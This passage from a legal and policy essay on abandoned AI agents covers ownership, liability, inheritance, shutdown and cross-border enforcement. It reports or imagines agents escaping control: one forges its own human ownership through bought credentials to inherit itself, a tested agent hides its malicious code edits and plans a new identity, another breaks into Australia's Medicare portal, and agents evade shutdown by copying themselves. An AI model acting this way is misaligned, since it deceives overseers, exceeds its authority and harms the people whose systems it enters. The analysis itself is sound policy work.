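The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted on 16 February 2017, asked the European Commission to consider combining a register, compulsory insurance and a fund. Each robot would have an individual number in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could use the number to learn which fund covered it, who had contributed and how much the fund would pay for damaged property. The Parliament left open whether there should be one fund for all robots or a separate one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once or regularly.

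Mondaq reports that a manufacturer, programmer or owner who paid into the fund could limit their liability. That would encourage people to contribute, but it could recreate the judgment-proof problem among those who can pay. A company with $10 million whose liability is capped at $50,000 has no more reason to be careful than an operator whose entire savings are $50,000. A cap would be safer if more dangerous robots required larger contributions, or if careless contributors lost its protection.

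The proposal would also have excluded most of the agents relevant here, because the resolution's description of a smart robot required at least some physical form. A newsletter agent, unlike a delivery robot, could not have had a number.

The resolution was only a recommendation. According to Insurance Journal (2017), the Commission could decline to follow it but had to give its reasons, and the Parliament rejected a separate tax on robot owners to support workers who lost their jobs. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports one early reply, that the EU already had legislation on robots, including the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive. But those are safety rules, and they provide no compensation for a victim who cannot find the owner.

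In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission supported compensation funds for victims who have a valid claim that nobody can pay. The Commission did not propose such a fund. Its draft AI Liability Directive, since abandoned, left compulsory insurance for a later review. The EU therefore has no general requirement to insure AI agents and no fund for people harmed by untraceable ones.

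## Ownership and legal status of an agent without an owner

An insurer or a compensation fund can pay the victim of an abandoned agent, but the agent may still be running afterwards, with money in its wallet and customers waiting for work. Whether anyone may sell, repair or delete it depends partly on who owns it. If nobody does, the law could assign it a new owner, treat it as something nobody can own, or let people sue the agent itself.

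### Abandonment in property law

An owner abandons a thing by giving up possession and intending never to take it back. Someone who leaves an old sofa on the pavement has usually abandoned it, and the next person who takes it home to keep becomes its owner. A dropped $20 note is only lost, so a finder may keep it against everyone except the person who dropped it. Fagan contrasts this with a $20 note inside a wallet that a customer leaves in a restaurant. Courts usually call the wallet mislaid, and the restaurant has to look after it for a reasonable period before claiming it.

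Most agents that lose their operators are not abandoned in this sense, because nobody decided to give them up. After the retired teacher's death, the estate owns whatever parts of the bird newsletter the teacher owned, even if the family has never heard of it. Those parts may not include the newsletter program, which the teacher probably used under licence. The estate would get the instructions, the subscriber list, the money and any accounts whose terms allow a transfer.

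Giving up ownership, like giving up supervision, does not end an operator's liability for earlier carelessness. American law on contaminated land goes further, because a company that owned a site when hazardous waste was dumped there can owe clean-up costs long after selling it.

Owners cannot always give up property that has become a burden. In 1995, a Pennsylvania court ruled that a couple could not abandon a building plot they had no use for, so they still owed fees to the local residents' association. That rule is about land, but a court could treat someone who renounces an agent mainly to escape its debts the same way.

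### Fagan's rules for traceable and untraceable agents

Fagan would base ownership on whether anyone can trace the agent to its originator. The originator would keep ownership of a traceable agent under the doctrine of accession, which gives the owner of one thing whatever is closely connected to it. For example, the owner of a cow also owns her calf, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest.

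Fagan imagines a company whose agent looks for gaps between existing patents and secretly creates a second business, which sells medical software based on inventions the agent has not reported. Tyler Cowen would say that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without instructions. Fagan would give the second business to the company, because everything the business sells depends on what the company built. Fagan admits that the comparisons with animals and crops are loose, since a calf needs its mother and an agent can operate far from its creator. The stronger argument is that companies will invest less in agents if they cannot keep what the agents produce.

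An untraceable agent would go to whoever first takes custody of it, as a wild animal goes to whoever catches it. For an encrypted agent, custody would mean getting decrypted access, which is easy to verify. Fagan argues that this rule does not discourage investment if the creator did not expect the loss. Suppose an agent is worth $100 and costs $91 to build. A creator who expects a 10 per cent chance of losing it values it at $90 and does not build it, but one who never considered the possibility builds it regardless of who would get the lost agent. This argument will weaken if abandonment becomes common enough for creators to expect it.

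An exception applies to an agent on a private server that only one firm uses. That firm would own the agent, because the agent very probably originated there. A cloud company would not own an agent just because it rents out the server. Fagan reasons that Amazon, for example, did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it.

The race to take custody can waste money. If two specialists each spend $4,000 trying to decrypt an agent worth $10,000, one of them gets nothing and the total gain is only $2,000. With a third competitor, there would be a total loss of $2,000. The race may also be illegal, since breaking into an account on someone else's server is a crime in the United States. Fagan replies that legislators could change the law, but a general permission to break in would let a thief claim to have thought that an agent was ownerless when its operator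 was on holiday. A court or agency should therefore declare an agent abandoned before anyone may try to capture it.

Some agents would cost more to capture than they would earn. If decryption costs $15,000 and the agent would bring in $9,000, nobody will capture it without a reward of more than $6,000. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay bounties in such cases, including to eliminate malicious agents. A bounty is worth paying if the capture prevents more harm than it costs.

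Fagan opposes making the state the default owner because the state would not control the agent until someone secured it, and the state's claim would discourage others from competing to secure it. But a state can own something and still pay people to retrieve it. In Britain, unclaimed shipwreck material goes to the Crown after a year, and whoever recovered it can still receive a salvage payment.

### Who would accept the liabilities

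Fagan wants untraceable agents to end up with owners who can pay taxes and compensation, but the person best at decrypting an agent may be unable or unwilling to pay. Suppose an agent has $20,000 in its wallet and has done $100,000 of damage. If the new owner takes on the old debts, they lose $80,000, so nobody will capture the agent. If the debts are cancelled, the new owner keeps the $20,000 and the victims get none of it.

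A better rule would make the new owner liable only for harm the agent causes after they take custody, and give earlier victims first claim on the wallet. The captor could then receive a fee, much as a liquidator does. This would also prevent a fraud in which an operator releases an agent anonymously, lets it run up debts and arranges for a friend to capture it free of those debts. The original operator should stay liable as well, in case somebody identifies them later.

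### Heirs, the state and named successors

When the operator is known but dead or dissolved, older rules of succession may provide an owner without a race.

| Route | Who receives the agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The operator's heirs, through the estate | They may not know about it, lack the passwords or refuse it |
| Ownerless property | The state | It may refuse a burdensome agent |
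| Named successor | Someone the operator chose in advance | Most operators will not choose anyone unless they have to |
| First possession | Whoever takes custody | Nobody wants an agent that only loses money |

An heir has a good reason to look for the passwords to a newsletter that earns $300 a month, so inheritance works well in that case. It works badly for an agent that owes money, because heirs can generally refuse a gift under a will, and the executor may then have to shut the agent down.

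English law gives the property of a dissolved company to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, meaning ownerless goods. The Crown can disclaim property it does not want, and the law then treats that property as never having passed to the Crown. This protects taxpayers from responsibility for a worthless factory full of chemicals, but it also makes the state least likely to keep the agents that most need an owner. Legislators could require a public official to shut down any agent the state disclaims.

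Naming a successor avoids much of the delay. The operator could give this person the passwords in advance, or arrange for a lawyer to release them. The successor should have to agree beforehand, because naming someone unwilling would achieve little.

### A fictional standard for inheriting agents

The most detailed plan for succession is ERC-42424, a fictional technical standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Hu and Fangting presented it in August 2026 and dated it 20 February 2035. It requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few of them vote, the agent passes to a collectively governed pool.

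ERC-7878, an existing Ethereum proposal, lets someone leave digital tokens to an heir, with executors and a waiting period after an announced death. Hu and Fangting extend the idea to an agent that keeps trading while people settle who owns it.

They then try to defeat their own design, using language models to help play attackers and defenders. Attackers take a living owner's agents by bribing witnesses to declare her dead. They also suppress news of real deaths to keep using stolen keys. Automatic inheritance gives an heir a reason to have the owner killed. The defenders respond by adding witnesses, delaying transfers, and giving the supposedly dead owner time to object, but each repair adds another institution to a system that was supposed to work without any.

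In the last round, the agent itself obeys the rules. It buys identity credentials on the grey market, hires people to pass biometric checks for it, and names a wallet it controls as its heir. When the real owner dies, the agent inherits itself, but the records still show a verified human owner. Hu and Fangting conclude that a rule requiring a human owner is no stronger than the test used to verify that the owner is human.

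This thought experiment, which no agent has carried out, identifies a weakness that any inheritance register would share. The agent could also pay a real person to lend their name, as a dishonest operator could. Requiring the heir to appear in person, show that they can stop the agent, and accept liability for it would be a better safeguard than a stricter test of whether the heir is human. Hu and Fangting leave open what happens when every heir refuses, and they concede that their standard binds only people who choose to use it.

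### Pythons, mustangs and feral pigs

Animals raise similar problems because they too can move, feed themselves and do damage after their owners have gone. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, compare abandoned AI-controlled objects with the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades. Pet owners or breeders probably released a small number of the snakes before 1985. According to research they cite, raccoons and opossums have since declined by 99 per cent and rabbits have effectively disappeared. Florida cannot identify anyone to sue because no one tagged the original snakes, and no individual could afford to repair the damage anyway.

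Stone and Stone write about physical machines, such as a self-driving taxi that pays for its own power out of its fares, but their definition of abandonment suits software too. They would treat an AI-controlled object as abandoned if its last registered owner disclaims it or can no longer show control over it. A regulator could test control by asking the owner to give the object an instruction, and the owner would fail if the object did not obey within a set time. The test could be annual, monthly, daily or continuous, depending on the danger.

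This test suits agents much better than one based on intention to give something up, which is hard to prove when the operator has died or forgotten the agent. It would also cover an operator who has lost the keys but still wants the agent. But a regulator cannot apply it to an agent nobody has registered.

Florida has paid people to remove pythons since 2017. Selected hunters receive an hourly wage, plus at least $50 for each python longer than four feet and $200 for an active nest. Stone and Stone call bounties "somewhat effective" but describe the wider fight as a losing battle. Their main lesson is to collect the money earlier, by charging owners a licence fee based on how hard the object would be to catch. Whoever captured an abandoned object would receive the fee, while an owner who disposed of the object properly would get some or all of the fee back.

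The refund gives owners a reason to remove their agents, which Florida's programme never gave people who bought snakes. But software is easier to copy than pythons are to breed. A bounty hunter who received $500 for every captured copy could make twenty more and claim $10,000. A single deposit for each registered agent, paid out once when all its copies are removed, would avoid this.

Stone and Stone also suggest making the uncontrolled release of dangerous objects a crime. Hu and Fangting compare their inheritance standard to laws against abandoning animals, which tie each animal to a named person. Such laws cannot deter an owner who has died, so a law against abandoning agents would also need to require a successor or automatic shutdown.

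The legal status of a feral animal is partly a political choice. Hu and Fangting observe that American law protects wild mustangs as heritage, while governments eradicate feral pigs as pests. They expect some ownerless agents to attract defenders, as mustangs have. They also point out that feral animals do harm because they are good at surviving, not because they malfunction. An abandoned agent that works perfectly can therefore be as dangerous as a faulty one.

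### Code that nobody can own

An abandoned agent can have a new owner only if someone can own it. In 2024, an American court ruled that some software cannot be owned. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to make their payments hard to trace. It uses smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them money.

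The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash under a law that lets it block foreign "property". Six users sued. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the trial judge sided with the Treasury, partly because the contracts earned revenue for the organisation that ran the service. The appeal court reversed that decision on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, in an opinion by Judge Don Willett.

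The appeal court reasoned that property must be capable of being owned. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) explains that nobody could change or remove these contracts, so nobody, including the people who wrote them, could own or control them. The Treasury's own definition of property did not help its case because, as the court observed in a passage quoted on the law blog Notice & Comment, everything on the Treasury's list, from money to deeds, can be owned.

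The ruling is narrow. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) notes that Tornado Cash also had contracts that people could change, and that the users sued only over the ones nobody could change. The court was interpreting a sanctions statute and did not decide who pays when unchangeable code harms someone. Other federal appeals courts do not have to follow the ruling.

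Few agents resemble those contracts, because even an agent without working keys normally runs on a machine that somebody can switch off. *Van Loon* is most relevant to an agent's unchangeable parts on a blockchain, such as a program that collects its payments. Fagan's race would fail for those parts because nobody could ever take custody of them, but their creator could still be liable for releasing them.

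### Suing the agent itself

If neither an owner nor a successor exists, a victim might sue the agent itself. Leibo and colleagues argue that this does not require deciding whether the agent is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so a court could let people sue an agent and take its money without giving it a vote or a right to exist.

Leibo and colleagues use the ship as their main precedent. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind several companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. Officials arrest the ship in port, and if the owner does not come forward and pay, the court can sell the ship and its cargo to satisfy the claim. Leibo and colleagues propose a similar action against an ownerless agent, in which a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its software.

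They consider a simpler rule, that every lawful agent must have a human sponsor, but reject it as insufficient because sponsors die, hide or disappear, and a useful agent may outlast them. They imagine an agent that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps doing so after its owner is gone. It might work well for years and then become harmful as circumstances change. They propose instead to register such an agent as a limited legal person and let a court cancel the registration.

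The comparison with ships works well for hidden owners but less well for assets. A ship is worth money, can only be in one port at a time and cannot copy itself. A copy of an agent's software may be worth nothing to a buyer, which would leave only its wallet and registration worth seizing. Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent could escape a penalty by copying itself under a new identity, as dishonest directors do when they close an indebted company and open another. They suggest requiring each registered identity to have substantial money at stake.

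Courts may not need to treat an agent as a legal person to get these benefits. In 1998, Britain's House of Lords treated a claim against a ship as a claim against its owner, yet English courts can still arrest ships. A legislature could likewise allow claims against an agent's wallet without making the agent a person.

### Companies without members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern found a way for software to use a company's legal personality without any new law on AI. As Fagan describes it, a person forms a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do what a program decides, and then withdraws. The company can own property and sign contracts, but no human is in charge. An ordinary Delaware corporation cannot work this way because its directors must be human.

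A model American statute dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Fagan argues that the founder may be able to change this limit in the operating agreement, because the statute does not list it among the rules that an agreement cannot change. New York allows 180 days or another period set in the agreement. Fagan is still unsure whether a company without members could lawfully continue after the allowed period.

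Victims could sue such a company and would usually have an address for court papers, but the company might have no assets. If the founder set it up to avoid liability, courts can sometimes disregard the company and hold the founder liable. Victims would have to prove this purpose, though, and the founder might be hard to find.

### Whether to admit lawful ownerless agents

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that ownerless agents will inevitably arrive and are not necessarily criminal. His plan for identifying agents would admit lawful ownerless agents and blacklist criminal ones.

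Ball would restrict these agents' purchases of property, and would let an agent operate construction equipment only if a human is responsible for it. He does not want an agent to buy every house on his street and bulldoze them. He hopes people's relationship with these agents will be like their relationship with trees, which produce oxygen without anyone paying them.

The argument is persuasive for existing agents that nobody can easily stop. It is less persuasive as a policy towards people considering releasing one, because official acceptance would make release more attractive. A law could accept existing agents and still punish anyone who deliberately launched another without financial security to cover the harm it might do. Ball's plan also depends on agents changing their behaviour when crime becomes less profitable, and nobody has shown that abandoned agents would do so.

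Fagan objects to giving agents personhood because it would not solve the problem of tracing them. Like a dishonest human operator, an agent with its own legal identity could create untraceable agents, have them do the risky work and secretly collect their earnings. The law would still need to find an owner behind the hidden agents.

### Seizable assets and liable makers

Personhood could also protect the people who profit from an agent. Qu and colleagues warn that it could become a "liability shield", since a maker could release a dangerous agent and tell victims to sue the agent. They accept that a limited legal identity might be useful, because courts need a target that can hold money, carry insurance and obey an order. But they would still hold liable anyone who materially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from it, especially anyone who left out required safeguards.

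Suppose the translation-selling agent has $12,000 in its wallet and its customers have lost $90,000. If the agent alone is liable, the customers recover $12,000. Under Qu and colleagues' approach, they can take the $12,000 and claim the other $78,000 from the programmer. This approach is the best of the proposals for agents with money, if a court can freeze the wallet. Legislators would need to define "materially" carefully, or it could cover a host that rented out a server in good faith.

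### Who would end up with each agent

Fagan treats an agent whose originator has dissolved as available to whoever takes it first, but the furniture company's ordering agent would be worth little to a taker because it has no income and keeps ordering timber on credit. If the company were English, its rights in the agent would pass to the Crown, which could disclaim them. Stone and Stone's test would be more useful. If a director had to demonstrate control every month, the regulator could declare the agent abandoned within about a month of the company's dissolution, and the host could then delete it.

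A public correction matters more to the private citizen accused of fraud than a new owner for the agent. A claim against the agent could let a court declare the accusation false even if the operator stayed hidden and the wallet was empty. Under Fagan's rule, a citizen who captured the agent would own the software that had defamed them, and would need protection from claims by its other victims.

Under Fagan's rule, the programmer who made the translation-selling agent still owns it, despite having destroyed the keys, because the programmer can be traced. *Van Loon* would be a weak defence because the host still controls the server. If the agent were put in a company without members, the customers could also sue the company, but this should not release the programmer from liability.

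## Shutting agents down and enforcing the law across borders

To stop an agent, somebody has to cut off something it depends on, such as its server or its money. A new owner or a court judgment doesn't do this by itself. Each company that could act controls only part of what the agent needs, and may be outside the jurisdiction of the victim's courts.

### What each company can cut off

| Company | What it can cut off | What may keep working | Usual authority |
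|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The running program and its stored data | Copies on other hosts, money in the wallet | Its contract with the customer, or a court order |
| Model provider | The agent's means of choosing its next step | The rest of the program, until it finds another model | Its usage policy, or a court order |
| Payment company or stablecoin issuer | Money in one account, or in one kind of token | Prepaid computing, other currencies | Its terms, sanctions law, or a freezing order |
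| Domain registrar | The agent's web address | The server, which can use a new address | Its registration agreement, or a court order |

The host is the best place to start, because deleting the server ends the process. That would be enough to stop the dissolved furniture company's ordering agent. The other companies matter when the host refuses to act or nobody knows which company is the host.

A model provider can close the agent's account, but the agent can change models. Qu and colleagues name services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, so an agent with a wallet might find a replacement within minutes. However, many copies may share one account, and closing it could stop them all at once.

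A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. Nobody can disable a blockchain wallet, but the main stablecoin issuers can freeze their own tokens inside it. Hu and Fangting expect control over agents on blockchains to move to outside services like these, an approach they call "quarantine rather than culling". The US GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers of payment stablecoins to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze them. However, an agent can exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin, which has no issuer, before the order arrives. A freeze also doesn't stop an agent from running on a server whose rent is prepaid for eight months.

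A domain registrar sells web addresses and can make one stop working. Since 2024, registrars' contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates web addresses, have required them to act against phishing, malware and similar technical abuse. These requirements do not cover a false article about a private citizen, so the citizen would probably need a court order to have the address disabled. Even then, the article would stay on the server, and the agent could publish it again at a new address.

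Closing one account may achieve little if the agent can open another. Techdirt describes an incident at the British government's AI Security Institute in which an agent being tested tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

### Authority and notice

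Most shutdowns don't require a judge. Hosting contracts normally let the host suspend a customer for abuse or non-payment, often without notice in an emergency. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content from anyone. A host that knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly can lose its legal protection against claims over that content, so a well-documented report could help the private citizen sooner than a lawsuit would. If the host removes something, it must generally give the customer its reasons.

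A cautious host may still want a court order, since a customer it cut off by mistake could sue. American federal courts can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. Microsoft got one in 2010 against 277 web addresses that controlled Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, even though it did not know who ran the network.

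A host that emails an agent's operator and gets no reply can't tell whether the operator has died, is on holiday or is hiding. The safest procedure is to suspend the agent, keep a copy of its data, try to reach the operator or an heir, and delete nothing for perhaps 30 days. This preserves evidence for victims and lets an operator who returns restart the agent. The host should give notice before suspending a harmless agent over an unpaid bill, but can give it afterwards if the agent is selling confidential documents.

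A wrongful suspension usually costs little to correct. The bird newsletter, with 200 subscribers at $4 a month, would lose at most about $27 a day while offline. Suspending an agent that handles hospital supplies could do more harm, and a host often cannot tell what its customers' software does. Operators of such agents could give the host an emergency contact and a description of what would fail if the agent stopped.

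### What remains if the agent has copies abroad

Suppose an agent has twelve copies, three in each of four countries. Hosts in three countries delete their copies within a day, but the fourth country's courts take six months to issue an order. If the number of copies doubles every four days, the three remaining copies will become twelve again in eight days.

Authorities therefore have to delete the copies at nearly the same time or cut off something they all share, such as a wallet, model account or web address. Copies with separate wallets and open-weight models share very little, so authorities would have to find and remove each one individually.

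Qu and colleagues doubt that rules tied to a company or a place will work well against agents that can move between hosts and countries. They argue that control by cloud companies and governments affects how many such agents exist but cannot rule them out. That is probably right, though the number matters a great deal to victims. They suggest instead making the environment less hospitable to these agents, for example by watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, adding costs to fully automated transactions, and asking for proof that a human is involved at sensitive points. A host that noticed a customer's program renting a new server every four days could investigate before the program had twelve servers.

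### How police removed PlugX

The nearest precedent for removing abandoned software from computers in many countries is an operation against PlugX, a family of programs that give hackers remote control of other people's computers. The Hacker News (2024) reports that hackers linked to China have used PlugX since at least 2008. One version, from about 2020, was a worm that copied itself onto any USB drive in an infected computer and then onto the next computer that used the drive.

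Infected computers kept contacting a control server at one fixed internet address for commands, though by September 2023 nothing answered there. Researchers at Sekoia, a French security company, acquired the address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that their server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, requests came from more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses making contact on a typical day. These are not counts of computers, since one computer can use many addresses over time.

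The worm did not check who was sending its commands, so whoever held the address could take over the infected machines. Leaving them alone was therefore risky too. *Unplugging PlugX*, Botconf's summary of the researchers' talk, warns that anyone who took over the server or intercepted its traffic could have used the "dead" network maliciously.

Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove the PlugX worm. The first was to use its self-delete command, which a single reply from the server could trigger. This cleaned the computer but not any infected USB drive. The second was to send a small program that could also clean a drive if one was plugged in at the time. The researchers called this method "very intrusive" because it deleted files the worm had gathered and moved the user's own files to a different folder.

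Sekoia controlled the server but left the decision on cleaning to national authorities. According to The Record, a computer in one country may connect through another, for example by satellite, so each government was to list the networks it wanted cleaned. The government would then have three months of access. France began its operation on 18 July 2024 under the Paris prosecutor, with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The first hundred or so victims it helped were in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria.

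Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks and 22 showed interest in removing the worm, but only ten went ahead. Most countries the worm had reached did not take part, even though the removal tool was free and the worm had a built-in delete command. The server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 internet addresses. Sekoia explained that this number was small because the countries that asked for removal were not the most infected, and some had approved only certain networks.

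### The American warrants

In the United States, a federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants to delete the PlugX malware in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, published that January, reports that the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

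The legal basis was Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A judge can normally authorise searches only within the court's own district, but this rule lets one judge authorise remote searches in many districts if investigators are looking into criminal damage to computers in at least five districts. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* treats the worm as both evidence of the crime and the tool that committed it. The FBI could therefore "seize" the worm, and the seizure consisted of deleting it.

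The French-controlled server requested each infected computer's internet address, then sent the self-delete command to those in the United States. The command erased the worm's files, removed the settings that restarted it, stopped the program and deleted what was left. The warrant did not allow the FBI to copy the owners' documents or change anything else.

Nobody asked the owners for consent, and most did not know they had the worm. The FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, because publicity might prompt the hackers to alter the worm. News sites had reported the French operation months earlier, which weakened that reason. The FBI then planned to notify owners through their internet providers and on government websites. Asking thousands of unidentified people first would have been impractical, but an owner whose machine broke after the deletion would have had no warning that the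 deletion might be the cause.

The FBI tested the command and told the court that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. That assurance would be harder to give for an AI agent than for a single well-understood program with the command built in, because the agent may have rewritten itself differently on each machine or may be doing something useful for the machine's owner. The safer course, as with PlugX, is to choose the least intrusive method that works, even if it leaves some copies behind.

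The US Department of Justice (2021) had already used this power, asking in an affidavit unsealed that April to remove hidden remote-control programs from privately owned email servers. It relied on the same rule in an application concerning Qakbot, another network of hijacked computers (US Department of Justice, 2023). American judges have accepted remote removal from private machines several times, although each time the target was a hacker's program.

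The rule would not cover some abandoned agents. It applies to investigations of deliberate damage to computers, so it could cover an agent whose maker told it to break into other people's devices. But if an agent started doing this without being told to, investigators might have no human suspect with the required intent. The Next Web notes more generally that computer-misuse laws assume a human intruder. The rule also does not cover an agent on a legitimately rented server, but in that case an order to the host would be simpler.

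PlugX was also unusually easy to remove because it had a working delete command and accepted commands from whoever controlled a single address. The translation-selling agent accepts commands only from a key that no longer exists, so police who took over its web address still could not instruct it.

### One agent in four countries

Suppose the programmer of the translation-selling agent lives in Brazil and the agent runs on a server in Germany. It keeps $12,000 in stablecoins with an American wallet service. It has sold a Canadian firm's confidential documents, and the firm has lost $90,000. Lawyers would ask which states may make rules for the agent, which court may hear the firm's claim, and who can enforce the court's decision.

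Each of the four states can regulate part of this case. A state can regulate what happens on its territory, what its citizens do abroad and, more controversially, foreign conduct that causes serious harm at home. Brazil can regulate the programmer's release of the agent, Germany the server, the United States the wallet service, and Canada the harm to the firm. Their rules may conflict, since one country might make the programmer liable without fault while another requires proof of carelessness. Canadian courts usually apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, but for a leak that could be Germany, where the agent copied the documents, or Canada, where the firm was harmed.

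A Canadian court can hear the claim if the dispute has a "real and substantial connection" with the province, for example because the firm made the contract there. The programmer could argue that a Brazilian court would be more suitable, since the evidence about the release is in Brazil. If the programmer ignored the case, the Canadian court could rule for the firm without hearing the programmer's side. But the judgment would be of little use in Canada if the programmer had no property there. Suing in Brazil would be less convenient, but the firm would not then need to have a Canadian judgment enforced there.

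Enforcement is the hardest part because, as the Permanent Court of International Justice said in the *Lotus* case (1927), a state may not use its power on another's territory without permission. A Canadian judge cannot send officers into a German data centre. The firm would need a separate route in each country:

- In Germany, it could report the agent to the host, which might suspend it within days without any judgment.
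- In the United States, courts often enforce foreign judgments for money, but the $12,000 could be gone before the firm had one. It would need an American court to freeze the wallet early.
- In Brazil, the Superior Court of Justice must recognise a foreign judgment before anybody can collect on it.

The firm could therefore stop the agent in a week and still spend years trying to recover its money.

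Orders to do something are harder to enforce abroad than orders to pay money. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Within months, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States because it conflicted with an American law that protects websites from liability for other people's content. American courts might also block a Canadian order requiring an American model provider to cut off an agent worldwide.

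The citizen falsely accused of fraud would have even less help. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, whose members so far are mostly European, makes many judgments easier to enforce abroad but excludes defamation and privacy cases. American courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless it meets American free speech standards.

### Mutual legal assistance and the cybercrime conventions

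Police face the same limit on foreign territory, so they ask for help through mutual legal assistance. A Canadian investigator who wants the German host's records sends a request to Canada's central authority, which passes it to Germany's. German officials check it against German law and, if necessary, get a court order. The host's records are then sent back by the same route. In 2014 a Council of Europe committee found that replies typically took six to 24 months, which is long enough for a host that deletes its logs after 90 days to have erased the ones the investigator needs.

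The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, addresses that gap. About 80 states have joined, including all four in this example, but not Russia, China or India. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point, which other members can ask to preserve data for at least 60 days while they submit a formal request. The Convention also requires members to let their own authorities copy, block or remove data during a lawful search, so German police could disable the agent if the case met the requirements of German law.

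The Convention's hacking offences require intent. Its evidence rules cover any crime with electronic evidence, but a careless programmer may have committed no crime. Under the Convention, police can access stored data abroad without the other state's permission only if the data are public or somebody with lawful authority consents. An operator who has died cannot consent. Even when access is allowed, this rule lets police read data but does not authorise them to delete an agent.

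The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually extend cross-border cooperation to more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Russia and China have signed, but the treaty needs 40 ratifications and has not yet taken effect. Members would have to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

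Human rights groups object that some governments impose such sentences for peaceful criticism, so police could use the treaty to pursue dissidents abroad. Members may refuse requests that aim to punish political opinions, but a government that shares the requester's views might comply. The objection is serious for agents that publish anonymously, because records that identify the operator of a harmful agent could also identify a dissident operating an agent. The treaty also expressly protects state sovereignty, so it would not let one country's police delete an agent in another country.

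Since August 2026, a prosecutor in one European Union member state can order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. This shows that long delays are partly a choice. However, the system depends on courts that already trust one another, and it applies to evidence, not shutdowns.

### A state's duty to prevent harm

If a host ignores every complaint, the victim's government can press the government of the country where the agent is running. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

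Governments disagree about how far this duty binds them online. UN members have endorsed it as a voluntary norm covering computer attacks, and some also consider it legally binding. Either way, it requires only reasonable efforts, even if they fail. Germany would not owe compensation merely because the server was there, whereas a launching state can owe compensation for damage caused by a satellite it no longer controls. Germany might be at fault if it did nothing for months after Canada gave it the server's address and good evidence.

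For this duty to apply, the agent must also violate another state's rights. An attack on a foreign hospital network probably would, but selling one firm's documents might not. The duty helps most private victims mainly by giving their own diplomats an argument to make.

### The Medicare breach

Even a known and cooperative operator can take months to tell a foreign government what its agent did. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time.

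OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it nearly 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

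The breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, OpenAI took another 29 to report it, and the news took nine more to reach the top of government. OpenAI had identified the agent as its own, so difficulty in tracing it did not cause these delays. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent obtained patient records or personal information. With the same delays, a more harmful agent could have had nearly three months to do damage before its victim heard about it.

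OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that it should have handled its response better. A week later its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent. Late disclosure affected others besides Australia. Techdirt reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months before it became public that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki.

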